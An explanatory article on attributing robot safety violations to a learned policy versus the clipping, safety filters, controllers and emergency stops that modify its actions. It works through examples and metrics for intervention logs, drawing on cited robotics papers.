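# Attributing constraint violations when controllers and safety filters change a robot policy's actions

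## What happens to an action between the policy and the motors?

Attributing a robot's constraint violations means working out which part of its control system produced its safety record. A learned policy, usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands, generally does not drive the motors directly. Other components sit between the two, and several can shorten, redirect or cancel a command before the robot moves. This makes safety records hard to interpret. For example, two policies can each finish a hundred test runs without a collision, one because it steers around obstacles and the other because a safety filter (a component that checks each command and changes or replaces unsafe ones) stops the arm whenever it heads for an obstacle. Without the filter, the second policy would have collisions on its record. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, Gao,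 Gautam and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluators must attribute violations separately to the policy and to the safeguards that intervene.

### Policies, constraints and costs

Much current work on robot arms concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that map camera images and a language instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" directly to robot actions. Most learn by imitation, training on actions recorded while people steer an arm through the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical action as a relative displacement, which moves the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the tip of the arm) a given distance in a given direction. The VLAs in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) output six numbers for the change in position and orientation, plus a gripper command. A VLA often outputs several future actions at once, called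 an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the policy takes in a new observation and outputs the next chunk.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position to success, failure or time-out. A constraint is a requirement the robot must respect during an episode, and a violation is a failure to respect it. For example, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for simulated manipulation, defines eight kinds of constraint and gives each a threshold.

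| Constraint | Violation |
|---|---|
| Arm or gripper against furniture | Contact force reaches 200 N |
| Held object against furniture | Contact force reaches 200 N |
| Peak force across all monitored contacts | Contact force reaches 200 N |
| Bystander objects | An object outside the task moves 5 mm from its starting place |
| Tilt in transport | The held object tips 15° from its initial orientation |
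| Grasp slip | The held object slides down 2 cm while the gripper touches it |
| Joint torque | Any joint reaches 87 N·m |
| Self-collision | One part of the arm touches another |

The force limit is based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and the torque limit is the rating of the larger joints of the Franka Panda arm. Fan and colleagues present these limits as stand-ins for use in simulation, not as certification limits. They also switch off constraints that forbid something a task requires. For example, sliding a wine bottle into a rack requires a tilt of about 60°, so the tilt constraint does not apply, and opening a drawer requires moving it. Between three and seven of the eight constraints apply to each task, and an episode counts as safe only if the robot satisfies all of those at every time step.

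A cost function turns violations into a number. The simplest assigns 1 to each time step in violation and 0 to every other step, then adds these up over the episode. Some training methods maximise task reward while keeping the expected total under a budget. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can meet such a budget on average and still break the constraint in a particular episode. Fan and colleagues measure how far the contact force exceeds the limit instead of how long the violation lasts. Their severity index is 0 at the 200 N limit and 1 at a "severe" mark of 400 N, and rises linearly between them, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 500 N scores the maximum of 1. The episode takes the score of its worst violation. Whichever measure an evaluator picks, the result depends on what the robot did, which is not determined by the policy alone.

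### One command on its way to the motors

Suppose an arm is setting down a bowl near a glass. The gripper is at 0.10 m along one axis, the glass is 1 cm further along it, and the policy outputs "forward 2 cm".

Software first post-processes the policy's output. A network commonly produces normalised numbers or tokens, which the software must convert into metres and radians using the same scaling as in training. It must also interpret each number relative to the right reference. From 0.10 m, an increment of 2 cm and an absolute target of 0.12 m specify the same position, but if the tool's frame is rotated by 90° relative to the robot's base, the same positive number moves the gripper in a different direction depending on which frame is used. These conversions preserve the policy's proposed action as long as the conventions match those of training. Clipping and blending can change it. Clipping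 moves a value that lies outside a permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. Blending combines overlapping chunks of predicted actions. Gao and colleagues describe how ACT, an imitation-learning method, queries its network at every control step and averages the overlapping predictions, so the outgoing command may match none of them. The policy's proposal is therefore best recorded after conversion to physical units and before any clipping or averaging.

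The safety filter comes next, and it runs at every time step before the action is executed. Huang and colleagues write it as a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the action closest to the proposal that meets the safety requirement. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a typical filter into three parts: a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when and how to apply the fallback. Designs differ in how they choose the replacement action. For the bowl and the glass, the filter might cut the 2 cm step to half a centimetre. A time step at which the filter changes the proposed action is an intervention. When no safe action exists, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* falls back to an emergency stop.

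The low-level controller then converts the resulting command into joint or motor commands. For a position target, a common scheme computes each joint's torque from three terms: a stiffness multiplied by the error in joint angle, a damping constant multiplied by the error in joint velocity, and a correction for known loads such as gravity. The controller measures the joints and repeats the calculation many times before the next policy output arrives. It handles the arm's dynamics when the policy outputs positions, but a policy that outputs torques does much of the stabilising itself. The controller can also add hazards. When an arm under stiff position control hits an unexpected surface, the controller keeps pushing to remove the position error, and the contact force can become excessive.

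Rate and torque limits cap how quickly a joint may move and how hard it may push. For the Franka Panda, Fan and colleagues give torque limits of 87 N·m for the first four joints and 12 N·m for the wrist joints. Such limits are usually protective, but they can also undo a safety filter's correction. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) present a filter for whole-arm collision avoidance and note that avoiding a fast obstacle can require motion beyond the arm's velocity limits. Their safety guarantee also assumes that the low-level controller tracks the commanded velocity closely enough. The resulting motion can therefore be unsafe even when the filter's output is safe in theory.

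The emergency stop overrides everything else. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the actuators immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, and category 2 halts it with the power still on. Emergency stops generally belong to category 0 or 1. Stopping can itself be dangerous, since cutting power may release a load, and a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall. A stop also prevents whatever the policy would have done next, so violation counts do not include it.

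### Different orders, different clocks

The real Franka FR3 arm that Wilkinson and colleagues used doesn't follow this sequence. Software joins the VLA's chunk of 16 actions, treated as waypoints, into a continuous path for the gripper. The filter then does part of the controller's job by computing joint velocities that follow the path while keeping the arm and any held object clear of obstacles. Because the proposed action describes gripper motion and the filter's output describes joint motion, they have to be converted into common terms before one can be subtracted from the other.

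*VLA-Stem* (2026) departs further from the usual order. The VLA's chunk becomes a motion reference, and a second learned policy uses that reference, the robot's state and local obstacle information to issue the executable action at each control step. The evaluator has to choose which network counts as "the policy". If the question is about the VLA alone, the reference is the proposal and the second network is another layer that alters it. If it is about both networks together, the proposal is the second network's output.

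The layers also run at different speeds. Wilkinson and colleagues queried their VLA 10 times a second and ran the filter 150 times a second. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that rotates two balls in its palm under a 10 Hz planner and a 1 kHz position controller. They also report that π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions at a time and replans after 16 of them on 20 Hz robots or after 25 on 50 Hz robots. The robot therefore acts on the same observation for 0.8 or 0.5 seconds before replanning. If a person's hand enters the workspace during that interval, only the faster layers can respond. "One time step" may mean a millisecond or a tenth of a second depending on the layer, so any rate quoted per time step is ambiguous too.

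### Executed cost and the cost of the proposed action

A little notation keeps these quantities apart. Let *s* be the state of the robot and its surroundings. Let *a* be the proposed action, which the policy outputs before any other component changes it, and *u* the executed action, which goes to the robot after clipping, filtering and all other changes. If *F* stands for everything between the two, then

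*u* = *F*(*s*, *a*).

Let *c*(*s*, *u*) be the cost that results from sending *u* to the robot in state *s*. Then *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost that would have resulted from sending the proposed action *a* unchanged.

In the example with the glass, *a* is 2 cm and *u* is 0.5 cm. Without the filter, the proposal would have pushed the glass about 1 cm, twice the 5 mm that SafeVLA-Bench allows, so *c*(*s*, *a*) = 1. The shortened step does not move the glass, so *c*(*s*, *u*) = 0. If a more careful policy proposes 0.5 cm in the first place, the filter changes nothing and both costs are 0. The robot moves identically in the two cases, so an evaluator with only camera or force-sensor data on the motion could not tell the policies apart. Cao and colleagues identify the same many-to-one mapping as an obstacle to learning, because different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and the same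 outcome, so the training algorithm has little to distinguish them by.

The executed cost of an episode is the sum of *c*(*s*, *u*) over its time steps, with all protective layers active. Scores computed from the robot's motion are executed costs. For example, Fan and colleagues' scoring code uses recorded poses, contacts and torques. A log may also store the actions for replay, but the score does not depend on them. On an arm with a filter in front of it, this method would measure the safety of the arm and filter together. That measurement is suitable for deciding whether to switch on the whole system, but not for comparing policies or for moving a policy to a robot with a different filter.

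Logging *a* as well as *u* helps, but adding up *c*(*s*, *a*) over a filtered run does not give the unfiltered cost, which is what the same policy would incur with the filter switched off, because the robot would visit different states. Suppose the filter holds the gripper short of the glass while the policy repeats its 2 cm proposal for forty steps, and the proposals add up to a cost of 40. Without the filter, the gripper might have knocked the glass over on the first step, then finished the task or hit something else. Interventions can also carry the robot into situations that the training data barely cover, as Huang and colleagues stress, and the policy may make worse proposals there than it would have made without the filter.

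The distinction matters especially for VLAs because a standard VLA always outputs some action. In the definition Wilkinson and colleagues use, the policy maps every observation to a chunk of actions and has no separate output for declining. The nearest thing to a refusal is a chunk of near-zero displacements, and a policy trained by imitation will produce one in front of a hazard only if it has learned to. Wilkinson and colleagues add that a VLA has no input representation of free space and no mechanism for enforcing safety constraints outside its training distribution. Given a cluttered table unlike anything in its demonstrations, it still outputs a movement. If the arm halts short of the clutter, the halt may come from the policy or from any later layer, and only a record of *a* can show which.

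## When does clipping by a controller hide a violation?

Clipping hides a violation when the policy proposes a motion that would break a constraint and a fixed limit shortens or redirects that motion enough to avoid it. Much clipping has nothing to do with safety, though, and some of it makes motion more dangerous. LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks used to test VLAs, is a familiar example of clipping. It moves its arm through a controller from robosuite, a robot simulation framework. According to *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the controller clips each component of an action independently to the range from −1 to 1, then converts the result to physical units. A value of 1 stands for 0.05 m of translation or 0.5 rad (about 29°) of rotation. A policy that outputs 3 along one axis therefore produces the same command as a policy that outputs 1.

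### Per-dimension clipping and proportional scaling

Clipping each dimension separately can change the direction of a motion as well as its length. Suppose a policy proposes (2.0, 0.5) along two horizontal axes. In LIBERO's units, that is 10 cm forward and 2.5 cm to the side, about 14° from straight ahead. Clipping cuts the first component to 1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the command becomes 5 cm forward and 2.5 cm to the side, at about 27°. Proportional scaling multiplies both components by the same factor, here one half, which gives 5 cm forward and 1.25 cm to the side and keeps the heading at about 14°.

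The difference adds up over several steps. If the policy repeats its proposal until the gripper has moved 20 cm forward, the proposed path drifts 5 cm sideways and the clipped path drifts 10 cm. A glass 20 cm ahead and 10 cm to the side is almost 5 cm clear of the proposed path but directly on the clipped one, so the limit causes a collision unless the policy corrects the drift. If the glass is only 5 cm to the side, the proposed path hits it and the clipped path misses it, so the run counts as safe despite the policy's unsafe proposals.

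Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, used proportional scaling when they moved VLAs from simulation to a real Piper arm. To prevent abrupt motions, they allowed no arm joint to move more than 0.05 rad (about 3°) per control tick. If Δ*ⱼ* is the displacement that the policy requests for joint *j*, the software computes

α = min(1, 0.05 / max*ⱼ* |Δ*ⱼ*|)

over the six arm joints and sends αΔ*ⱼ* to each. A request for 0.10 rad at one joint and 0.04 rad at another becomes 0.05 and 0.02. The joints keep their relative speeds, so over a short step the arm heads in nearly the same direction as before.

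Proportional scaling preserves an action's direction but changes its timing. Deng and colleagues exempt the gripper from the limit, so the fingers can close at full speed while the arm lags behind its plan. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, measured the opposite mismatch in simulation, where the arm ran ahead of its plan while the fingers were closing. Success fell from 93.5% to 86.0% over 200 episodes, and the grasp slipped in at least one of them. A dropped object may itself be a violation, so proportional scaling is not always harmless.

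### Clipping at double speed

Hu and colleagues encountered robosuite's limit while changing the speed of trained policies. Their method modifies the policy's action chunks without retraining. To speed the robot up, it skips some of the predicted actions and enlarges the rest, by a factor of up to 1.8 when the user requests double speed. At that setting, 59.7% of actions had at least one component outside the range from −1 to 1. At normal and half speed, the limit affected almost no actions.

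To avoid the distortion, Hu and colleagues widened the accepted range to between −4 and 4 and the output range in proportion, so one unit still meant 5 cm. The largest action component they observed was 1.52, so no action exceeded the new bound.

That maximum also bounds how much the old limit could have altered those actions. If no component is more than *k* times the bound, per-dimension clipping can change a motion's direction by at most arcsin((*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)). For *k* = 1.52 this is about 12°, and no component would shrink by more than about a third. The old limit would have changed more than half of the commands, but each only moderately.

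The 59.7% is a share of commands, so it does not measure how many collisions the limit would have caused or prevented. Still, a software default like this one can distort a comparison. Hu and colleagues ran every speed-up method with the widened bound. The crudest method, which doubled the size of every action it kept, succeeded on 46% of attempts across ten tasks, compared with 89% at normal speed. Under the original bound, the controller would have cut back many of the enlarged actions, and the results would have reflected both the method and the limit. Hu and colleagues note that overshooting at speed can drive the gripper or a held object into a drawer or shelf. A violation count taken under the original bound might have missed some of those collisions.

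The real robot also had limits, of 35 mm and 60 mrad per step, but no command exceeded them at any speed tested. Clipping that never happened cannot have hidden a violation, so an evaluator who confirms from the log that no command exceeded the limits can leave that layer out of the attribution.

### Prevented violations, routine scaling and capped measurements

Clipping prevents a violation at a given step when the proposed action would have violated a constraint and the clipped action does not. Suppose a glass stands 6 cm in front of the gripper and the policy proposes moving 10 cm forward. Robosuite's limit stops the gripper after 5 cm, just short of the glass. But the limit doesn't depend on where the glass is, so if the policy proposes the same action again, the gripper knocks the glass over. The limit has then only delayed the violation, unless the policy uses the extra observation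 to change course. Speed limits are better at preventing violations of contact-force constraints, because a slower arm generally hits with less force.

Deng and colleagues report a possible example on real hardware. The task was to lift a can and set it down beside a pot, but the simulator's success test checked only where the objects ended up. Some policies learned to shove the pot towards the can instead. In simulation, a strong hit could push the pot unrealistically far. On the real arm, the same hit moved the pot much less, which they attribute to both real contact dynamics and "safety-limited actuation". They do not separate the two, so the contribution of the 0.05 rad actuation limit is unknown. Repeating the simulation with that limit would help to isolate it.

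On the real arm, the policy trained with RL-ZVP, a comparison method, still tried to shove the pot in 5 of 25 trials, while the policy trained with Prism-GRPO never did. A constraint on how far the pot moves would show fewer or milder violations on the real arm than in simulation, even though the RL-ZVP policy was no more careful there.

Other clipping is routine scaling. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GEOMIND*, tested six VLAs on tabletop tasks that require spatial reasoning. To fit the models to one action format, they clipped each output to between −1 and 1, multiplied it by a gain chosen for the model, and clipped it again. The gains ranged from 0.2 for Spatial-Forcing to 5.0 for SpatialVLA. With a gain of 5, an output of (0.6, 0.2) becomes (3.0, 1.0) and then (1.0, 1.0), which turns the heading from 18° to 45° even when no hazard is nearby. With a gain of 0.2, the second clip has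 no effect. An evaluator who treated every clipped step as a near miss would rate SpatialVLA as more dangerous than Spatial-Forcing because of a deployment setting.

Clipping can also make a violation unobservable when the cost is computed from a value that has already been capped. Suppose a cost applies whenever a joint's torque exceeds 87 N·m, and the controller caps the torque at 87 N·m before the software records it. A request for 130 N·m is then recorded as 87, and the cost is zero at every step for every policy. SafeVLA-Bench avoids part of this problem because its torque constraint counts any joint that *reaches* 87 N·m, so a large joint at its limit would register even if the recorded torques were capped. Requests for 88 N·m and 130 N·m would still look the same in such a record. The Panda's wrist joints are limited to 12 N·m, so they could never register.

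Clipping also hides violations when a cost penalizes gripper commands of more than 5 cm along any one axis per step, if the cost is computed from the command after robosuite clips it. The clipped command is the right one for judging the load on the machine, because it is what the motors were told to deliver. To judge the policy and controller that produced the request, the cost has to use the command from before clipping.

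### Where to record the raw action

Recording actions at the controller's input is often too late, because they may already have been clipped. Chen used two VLAs released through LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning. Their post-processing converts the network's normalised output into action units and then clips it to between −1 and 1 before it reaches the controller. At normal speed, a log of the controller's input would therefore contain no values outside that range, however large the original outputs were. Chen also multiplied the controller's bounds by four so that several planned actions could be added into one larger command. The wider bounds let these larger commands through but do not restore what post-processing has already clipped.

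The GEOMIND setup has the same pitfall. In Wang and colleagues' equations for the action format, the action symbol stands for the output after the first clip, so a log of that variable would be enough to reconstruct the second clip but not the first. Software may also limit different quantities in turn. *GOTT* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a system for controlling multi-fingered robot hands, clips each raw action to between −1 and 1 and scales it, to at most 8 mm or 0.052 rad per step for the wrist. It then adds the result to the previous target and clamps the new target to the robot's physical limits. A small action well inside the first range can therefore have no effect if the joint's target is already at the end of its travel.

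To reconstruct what happened, an evaluator needs the proposed action before any clipping, the values before and after each later limit, and the command finally sent. Where one function both converts and clips, the logging has to go inside that function. The log should also include the bounds in force, since Hu and colleagues and Chen each changed robosuite's defaults by a factor of four. Variable names are unreliable because "action" may refer to any of these values.

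### Measuring how much a limit changes

Three measures describe the effect of a limit. Let *a* be the raw action and *b* the action after the limit.

- **Share of steps clipped:** the number of steps at which *b* differs from *a*, divided by the number of steps in the episode.
- **Size of the excess:** the length of the difference *a* − *b*. Translation and rotation need separate figures, since metres and radians cannot be added.
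- **Change of direction:** the angle between *a* and *b*, which is arccos(*a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)). It is undefined if either is zero.

The table applies them to the examples above, in action units, with a bound of 1. Each row would count as one clipped step.

| Action before the limit | Rule | Action after the limit | Excess | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.5) | Per dimension | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.00 | 12.5° |
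| (2.0, 0.5) | Proportional | (1.0, 0.25) | 1.03 | 0° |
| (3.0, 1.0) | Per dimension | (1.0, 1.0) | 2.00 | 26.6° |
| (1.52, 0) | Per dimension | (1.0, 0) | 0.52 | 0° |

Proportional scaling removes slightly more of the motion than per-dimension clipping here, but it preserves the direction. The share of steps clipped would not reflect that difference, and a reduction of half a unit would count the same as a reduction of two. The gripper is best left out of all three measures because many grippers only open or close, and the software reduces their command to one of two values by design.

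These measures identify steps to examine, but they don't measure danger. A large excess is harmless in empty space, while a small one beside a glass may determine whether the glass falls. The evaluator must therefore compare the costs of the raw and clipped actions at those steps. Safety filters need a separate log because their corrections depend on the surroundings. When a speed cap and a filter both change a command, the evaluator must also work out how to divide the credit between them.

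### Clipping and tracking error

A robot may also fail to carry out a command that no limit has changed. This is tracking error, and it can look like clipping in a record of the motion. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, measure it by subtracting the commanded change in gripper pose from the change that the robot's own sensors register. If a limit sits between the policy and the robot, it matters which command the evaluator subtracts. With *m* for the measured motion, *a* for the proposed action and *u* for the executed action, all in the same units,

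*m* − *a* = (*u* − *a*) + (*m* − *u*).

The first bracket is the change made by clipping and any other layers, and the second is the tracking error. Suppose the policy proposes 2.0 units forward, the limit reduces this to 1.0, and the arm moves 0.8. The total shortfall is 1.2, of which clipping accounts for 1.0 and tracking error for 0.2. Without a record of *u*, an evaluator cannot separate the two contributions.

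Lee and colleagues model four causes of tracking error: friction, incorrect gravity compensation, play in the gears, and joints that flex under load. Any of them could distort a violation count. Friction might stop a slow push before the gripper touches the glass, which makes the policy look safer than it is. An arm carrying a heavier bowl than its controller assumes might sag and hit the glass, even though the proposed and executed actions were both safe. These errors can be large enough to matter. When they trained policies during deployment to compensate for the errors, average task success rose by more than 30 percentage points on each of two real arms.

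Compensation of this kind can also increase clipping. If a command of 1.0 produces a movement of 0.8, the method trains the policy towards a command of 1.2. A controller with a bound of 1 would clip that command, so the share of clipped steps would rise even though the intended motion had not changed.

Some gap between command and motion is normal, however. In LIBERO, Chen found that the gripper moved 12.8 mm per action unit, about a quarter of the nominal 50 mm, probably because each new command arrives before the arm has completed the last one. A policy trained on demonstrations recorded through the same controller has learned to act with that response, so the arm's normal response is the useful baseline. To find the range over which it holds, Chen sent constant commands along one axis at a time and checked whether the motion stayed within 5% of proportional. It did so up to 2 or 3 units,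 depending on the direction. When Chen cut the joint torque limits to 70%, the range along the forward axis shrank from 2 units to 1.25. A forward command of 1.5 would then pass a widened bound of 4 without clipping, but the torque limit would still keep the arm from moving the expected distance. This would appear as tracking error in a log of gripper commands, and only a comparison of requested and applied torques could identify the torque limit as the cause.

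Tracking error can build up to a hazardous level when software adds each action to the previous target instead of to the measured position, as in Liu and colleagues' system, which sends 10 actions a second. If an obstacle blocks the wrist while the policy keeps outputting the maximum action of 8 mm, the target moves 8 cm past the obstacle in one second, unless it reaches a physical limit first. Under stiffness control, the force on the obstacle grows with the distance between the target and the wrist. Every action is within its range, so the share of clipped steps stays at zero while the contact force rises.

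## What does a safety filter's intervention log measure?

An intervention log lists the time steps at which a safety filter changed the policy's action. Each entry means that the policy's proposed action violated the filter's rule, not necessarily that an accident was coming. Some filters switch to a backup controller, some make the smallest correction that satisfies a safety condition, and others block certain actions, so the same policy can produce very different logs with different filters.

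### Switching to a backup controller

A switching filter lets the policy act while a safety margin is large enough and otherwise hands control to a backup controller. Cao and colleagues used one such design, called Simplex, as a baseline. Engineers first build a simple backup controller and calculate an ellipsoidal region of states within which it keeps the system safe. The margin is 1 at the centre of the region and 0 at its edge. At each time step, the software computes the margin from the current state and sends the policy's action if the margin is above a threshold, or the backup's action if it is not. Because the margin depends only on the state, Simplex replaces every action the policy proposes when the margin is not above the threshold, including actions that would have steered the system back to the centre.

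Other switching filters simulate the proposal first. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them, model predictive shielding (MPS) and gatekeeper. At each update, MPS simulates the policy for one short interval, then the backup for a longer one. If the whole path is safe and ends in a region where the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely, the policy acts. If not, the backup takes over. Gatekeeper runs the same test for many switching times, starting with the longest, and lets the policy act if any passes.

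### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It assigns each state *s* a number *h*(*s*) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a gripper near an obstacle, *h* can simply be the distance *d* between them. The filter requires that *h* never fall too quickly:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*s*),

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero. The robot may approach the limit, but only more and more slowly.

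For the gripper, d*h*/d*t* is minus the approach speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*d*. If α is 2 per second and the gripper is 0.10 m from the obstacle, the filter caps the approach speed at 0.20 m/s. When the policy outputs 0.30 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.20 m/s.

When the robot can move in several directions, many actions satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the proposal *a* by solving

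minimise |*u* − *a*|² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*s*).

In most robot models d*h*/d*t* is linear in the command *u*, so the condition takes the form *b*·*u* ≤ *c*, where *b* and *c* depend on the state. A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program. With a single constraint there is no need for a numerical solver, because the solution has a closed form. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives it as a projection of the proposal onto the safe half of the action space:

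*u* = *a* − [max(0, *b*·*a* − *c*) / |*b*|²] *b*.

If the proposal satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter subtracts just enough motion along *b* to satisfy it. Suppose the policy proposes 0.30 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.10 m/s sideways. With *b* = (1, 0) and *c* = 0.20, the filter sends 0.20 m/s forward and 0.10 m/s sideways. The sideways speed stays the same, so the heading turns from 18° to 27° off the direct line to the obstacle.

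The closest action also depends on how the designer weights the action's components. The filter in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) uses a weighted norm to measure closeness. With one constraint, changing the weights alters the size and direction of a correction but not whether the filter intervenes in a given state.

When there are several obstacles, the filter needs several constraints. *Your Model Already Knows* uses one for each obstacle, excluding the object the robot is reaching for, and solves the program in about 11 ms. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) examines a shortcut that corrects only for the constraints the proposal violates. The shortcut can fail because steering away from a glass may send the gripper towards a vase that the original proposal would have missed. The paper gives a test for whether the shortcut matches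 the exact solution, and a search procedure for cases where it does not.

Sometimes no action within the robot's limits satisfies the condition. If the obstacle moves towards the gripper at 0.50 m/s from 0.10 m away, the gripper must retreat at 0.30 m/s or more, but the arm's top speed may be only 0.25 m/s. Cao and colleagues found that their barrier filter's optimization program could frequently become infeasible, especially near the safety boundary. While learning to balance a pole on a cart, a policy with this filter had about 44 violations on average, compared with none under Simplex. They note that more tuning might have helped.

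### Shields that block actions

Some filters choose from a finite list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to construct such a filter, called a shield. The designer first writes down the safety requirement and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the two as a game in which the environment may choose any response the model allows, and computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if every response the model allows leads to a state in that region.

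Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their shield with a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. At 94 litres, opening the valve could add 6 litres before it may close again, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. If inflow and outflow were both 1 litre a second, the level would not change and opening the valve would be harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to its model. It blocks an action when some environment that fits the model could cause a violation, even if the real environment would not.

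The shield's position determines what the log can contain. A shield placed after the policy replaces unsafe actions, and each replacement counts as an intervention. If the shield is placed before the policy, it limits the policy to a list of safe actions and never has to override a choice, so the intervention rate is zero however dangerous the actions the policy would otherwise choose. To compare the two arrangements, the evaluator must also record which action the policy would have chosen without the list.

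### Ten interventions and no collision

In the earlier example, the gripper is 0.10 m from an obstacle. If the filter runs at 20 Hz, it acts every 0.05 s. In that time, the proposed 0.30 m/s would have moved the gripper 0.015 m, leaving it 0.085 m from the obstacle. The filtered 0.20 m/s leaves it 0.09 m away. The intervention therefore did not prevent an immediate collision. Whether it helped prevent a later one depends on what the policy would have done next.

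Suppose the policy always approaches at 0.30 m/s but stops once it is within 0.05 m. It starts at 0.15 m, where the cap is exactly 0.30 m/s, so the filter does not change the first step. The gripper then reaches 0.135 m, the cap falls to 0.27 m/s, and the filter intervenes. From here each filtered step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten interventions the gripper is at 0.047 m and the policy stops. Without the filter, the policy would have stopped at 0.045 m after seven steps, without a collision. The filter mainly lengthened the approach from 0.35 to 0.55 seconds.

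A second policy behaves the same way but never stops. Without the filter, it would hit the obstacle after ten steps. With the filter, its first eleven log entries contain the same states, proposals and corrections as the careful policy's. The logs first differ at the twelfth step, when the careful policy proposes zero speed and the second proposes 0.30 m/s again. The first eleven entries therefore can't show which policy needed the filter. Finding out before the twelfth step requires a branch rollout, a short simulation that continues from a recorded state without the filter.

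### Steps, events and prevented violations

An intervention event is an unbroken run of intervened steps. A prevented violation is one that would have occurred without the intervention but did not occur with it. The table compares the two policies over a 100-step, five-second episode.

| Measure | Policy that stops at 0.05 m | Policy that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened steps | 10 | 99 |
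| Intervention events | 1 | 1 |
| Prevented collisions | 0 | 1 |
| Intervention rate | 10% | 99% |
| Mean correction on intervened steps | 0.12 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Time to first intervention | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |

Testing each step separately would give a misleading count of prevented collisions. For the policy that never stops, the first 21 interventions occur more than 1.5 cm from the obstacle, so skipping any one of them would not cause an immediate collision. The other 78 occur closer to the obstacle, and skipping any one of them would cause an immediate collision. A step-by-step count therefore gives 78 prevented collisions with a single obstacle that the gripper would have hit once. It also leaves out the first 21 interventions, although skipping all of them would have led to the same collision.

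The most common summary is the intervention rate. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, define it as the share of time steps at which the filter overrides the proposed action, averaged over episodes. If episode *i* has *Tᵢ* steps, of which the filter changes *Kᵢ*, the rate over *N* episodes is

(1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* *Kᵢ*/*Tᵢ*.

This average gives every episode the same weight. If the filter intervenes on 10 of 20 steps in one episode and 10 of 200 in another, the average is 27.5%, but pooling all the steps gives 9%. A longer time limit can also raise the rate, because a filter that holds an arm in front of an obstacle intervenes at every step until the episode ends. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives a similar formula but counts requests for human help as interventions, so its rates are not directly comparable with those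 of a filter that only edits actions.

Correction size is the length of *u* − *a*, again reported separately for translation and rotation. It helps distinguish a slight adjustment from a complete override, but an override also produces a small correction when the filter's replacement is close to the proposed action. The number of events is less sensitive to the time limit than the number of steps, but a filter that repeatedly switches on and off can split one approach into dozens of events. Evaluators can merge events separated by only a few steps if they report the gap they allowed. Time to first intervention measures how early in an episode the filter first changes the policy's action. It is undefined for episodes without interventions, so an average should be reported with the number of episodes it includes.

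All these measures assume that a filter is either on or off, but Cao and colleagues' own design, AutoSafe, blends the proposed action *a* with the backup's action *a*_safe. It sends (1 − λ)*a* + λ*a*_safe, where the weight λ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. A learned sharpness setting controls how suddenly λ rises. Halfway to the boundary, λ is about 0.38 at the lowest setting they allow and almost zero at the highest. Counting every step with λ above zero would make nearly every step an intervention, so it is more useful to record λ itself. Intervention counts for ordinary filters also need a small tolerance, since a numerical solver may return a command that differs from a safe proposal in the sixth decimal place.

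### What the log should contain

An evaluator who has only a list of steps where the filter intervened can compute the intervention rate but can't explain it. A useful log records the following at each step, including steps without interventions.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Proposed and executed action | Gives the size and direction of each change |
| State of the robot and its surroundings | Allows a simulation to restart from that step |
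| Active constraint | Identifies the obstacle or limit behind the correction |
| Responsible layer | Separates filtering from clipping and emergency stops |
| Filter version and settings | Identifies the rule in force |
| Solver status and computing time | Separates deliberate corrections from failures |

Logs that omit the policy's proposed action are easy to find, even in safety research. Tabbara and colleagues collected 5,000 simulated runs of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 without a safety filter, and 88.6% contained at least one violation. Their records for each step include joint positions and speeds, the positions of all movable objects, the distance to each obstacle and the executed action. The software clips each action before execution, but the list of recorded quantities does not include the value before clipping.

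The logged state should include the sensor data the filter received as well as the true positions. If a camera error makes a glass appear 3 cm too close, an intervention may be correct under the filter's rule but unnecessary. The active-constraint field should list both the constraints that the proposal violated and those that limited the final action. In the case of the glass and the vase, the proposal violated only the glass constraint, but both constraints may have limited the final action.

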